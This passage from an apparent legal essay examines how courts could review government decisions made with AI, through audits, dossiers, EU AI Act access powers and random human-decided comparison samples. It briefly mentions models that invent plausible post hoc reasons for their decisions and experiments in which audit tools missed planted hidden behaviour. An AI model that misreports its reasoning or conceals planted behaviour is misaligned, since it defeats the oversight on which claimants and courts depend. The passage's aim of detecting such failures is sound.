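Caputo wants courts to rely on tests of this kind. He rejects making agencies explain AI-assisted decisions in ordinary prose instead, because that invites post hoc rationalization. An agency could give a plausible explanation of an output without showing the court whether the system works.

Under his proposal, which he calls "deference to audit", an agency would compile the Model and System Dossier and have its system independently audited. The agency would measure how accurate the system is for different groups, try to make it fail, monitor it in use and record every change. A court would then presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but not simply by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

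This resembles the older presumption of regularity, except that the agency has to earn it. Human officials receive the presumption of regularity without any test, so on this point Caputo would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

He would also require the agency to update the Dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects whenever a model changed in a way that matters, for example if a retrained model approved a substantially different share of claims or began to rely on medical evidence where it had relied on work history. If the change altered the standard the agency applied in practice, the agency would have to follow the APA's process for amending a rule. He suggests that auditors could help detect such changes by comparing a model's activations on the same test cases before and after retraining. This is a less ambitious use of interpretability than searching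 for a motive, but almost any retraining will alter some activations, so auditors would still have to find out whether the differences affected decisions.

Caputo spends much of his article criticizing the buildup of procedure in American government, so he has to answer the objection that the Dossier is more of the same. His main reply is that an agency can spread the cost of one audit across many decisions. If an audit costs $2 million and the model decides 500,000 claims, the audit adds $4 per claim. For the proposal to work, though, the cost of oversight must also grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. He accepts that if audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, the Dossier will be "another sediment layer" and his proposal will have failed.

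His answers to several other objections are mostly practical:

| Problem | Caputo's remedy |
|---|---|
| A model invents a plausible reason for its decision | Check its citations against the file, and test the stated reason against its decisions in similar cases |
| Officials approve whatever the model recommends | Audit their responses at random, and track how often they overrule it |
| A vendor resists scrutiny | Write audit rights into the contract, and let courts see secret material under a protective order |
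| An agency hides a political choice inside the software | Make it state who chose, for example, which errors to tolerate, and why |

The second of these would have been useful in the humanities grants case, where the government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. On vendors, Caputo argues that a system so secret that nobody can evaluate it should not make decisions that affect people's rights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* goes further and argues for transparency duties that would bind private vendors directly. Such duties would help when a contract does not mention access, because an agency cannot hand over access that it never bought.

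He is less convincing about who would do the auditing. He acknowledges that units inside an agency may lack independence or share its blind spots. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, and the agencies' inspectors general are more independent but would need many more technical staff.

Current audits may also miss problems. Even the best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments often missed the planted behavior. An ordinary benefits model may be easier to audit, but a court should still be cautious about presuming a system is sound because an audit found nothing.

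A good audit may also do little for an individual. Suppose a model reaches the right result in 96 percent of claims and its errors do not favor any group. The agency would have earned deference, but 20,000 of the 500,000 claimants would still have received a wrong decision. Each would have to find the flaw in her own case, with a presumption against her on the technical part. Caputo wants claimants to get better explanations and help with appeals, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

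He also raises a more speculative idea. He writes that existing law holds experts to account for "what experts say they did, not for what they actually did". If interpretability became reliable, reviewers could check whether a model had relied only on considerations that the law allows. Judges would ask whether competent people had done the analysis and whether others had reviewed it, as they do now with scientific evidence, rather than read activations themselves. Agencies could then drop some of the procedures that exist only because nobody can see how officials reason.

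Caputo admits that interpretability may never fully explain how large models work. Removing existing procedures before internal evidence has proved reliable is therefore risky. If the evidence turns out to be poor, adding it to those procedures would waste money, but removing procedures in reliance on it could leave claimants with no protection. Caputo would keep some procedures in any case, because they also let the public take part in government.

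### Rules about when to look inside

European law already sets a threshold for going beyond documents and tests. Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products comply with the law, must get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data where necessary for their work. The company that supplies the system must provide this access. It must also provide the source code if the authority makes a reasoned request, but only when the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the authority has exhausted the tests, audits and checks it can do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

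In practice, this power will have little use until the postponed high-risk requirements begin to apply to benefit decisions in December 2027.

"Source code" is also an awkward term for what an authority would need, because the code that runs a language model is fairly generic and the model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, which the provision doesn't mention. An authority that received only the code would learn very little about why the model denied a claim. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) reached a compatible conclusion about prediction systems used by American cities. They argued that meaningful transparency does not usually require releasing trade-secret code, but does require governments to record what they wanted from an algorithm and how they tested it, and contractors to tell the agency how they developed it.

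Article 74 and *Overton Park* both make a reviewer start with the outer evidence, but they differ on what lets her go further. *Overton Park* asks whether somebody behaved badly. Article 74 asks whether the evidence already available is enough to answer the question. The two tests can give opposite answers about the same disability model:

| What the reviewer knows | Strong showing of bad faith? | Outer evidence insufficient? |
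|---|---|---|
| Emails show that the agency wanted fewer approvals and wrote the model's instructions to get them | Yes | Probably not, since the emails and instructions explain the result |
| Older claimants lose more often, nobody intended it, and further tests do not reveal the cause | No | Yes |
| Staff altered the logs after a claimant sued | Yes | Yes, if nobody can restore them |
| The records are consistent and complete, but false | Not until somebody discovers it | Apparently not |

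The second row is the most important one for AI. A bad-faith test makes some sense for officials, because questioning them about their motives comes close to accusing them, and the written record is usually enough to judge the decision. Applied to a model, the test would prevent a reviewer from investigating a harmful pattern that nobody intended. Such failures are likely to be common, since developers do not choose most of what a model learns.

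The last row shows a weakness in both tests, because a reviewer would have no reason to ask for more if a false record were as tidy as the one Brandes wrote.

American law once came closer to the European approach. When Justice Marshall allowed the district court to question officials who had made no findings, his test was whether the evidence was sufficient, and nobody had to prove bad faith. In *Camp v. Pitts*, the Court later preferred to get a fuller explanation from the agency, which is a reasonable remedy when the agency knows why it acted. But if an agency let a model decide and doesn't know why the model denied the claim, sending the case back for a better explanation will mostly produce a guess or a new decision.

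Another provision of the AI Act, Article 92, depends partly on what is at stake. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that developers adapt for many tasks, when the information it has requested is insufficient to check whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate serious risks they pose across the EU, without first showing that documents are insufficient or that anyone misbehaved. A court reviewing one benefit denial has less reason for such a broad power, but an authority responsible for a model that decides half a million claims might want something similar.

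Whether outside evidence is enough depends on how much of it an agency produces, and agencies could produce more. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that an agency using an algorithm reserve a random set of cases for people to decide. Courts and the public could then compare the algorithm's decisions with the human decisions without technical access to the system.

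Suppose the disability agency receives 10,000 claims, sends 1,000 at random to examiners and gives the other 9,000 to the model. The examiners approve 40 percent of their claims and the model approves 35 percent. Because the agency assigned the claims at random, the two groups should be equally strong, apart from chance. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is roughly three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 500 such comparisons.

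The comparison would show a reviewer that the model is applying a different standard from the examiners, and she could start by reading the kinds of claim on which the two differ most. If the files and further tests don't explain the difference, she has a specific reason to ask for the weights. The difference would not prove that the model is wrong, since the examiners may be too generous. The comparison also wouldn't help much if the model had learned its biases from the examiners' past decisions, because both would then make the same mistakes.
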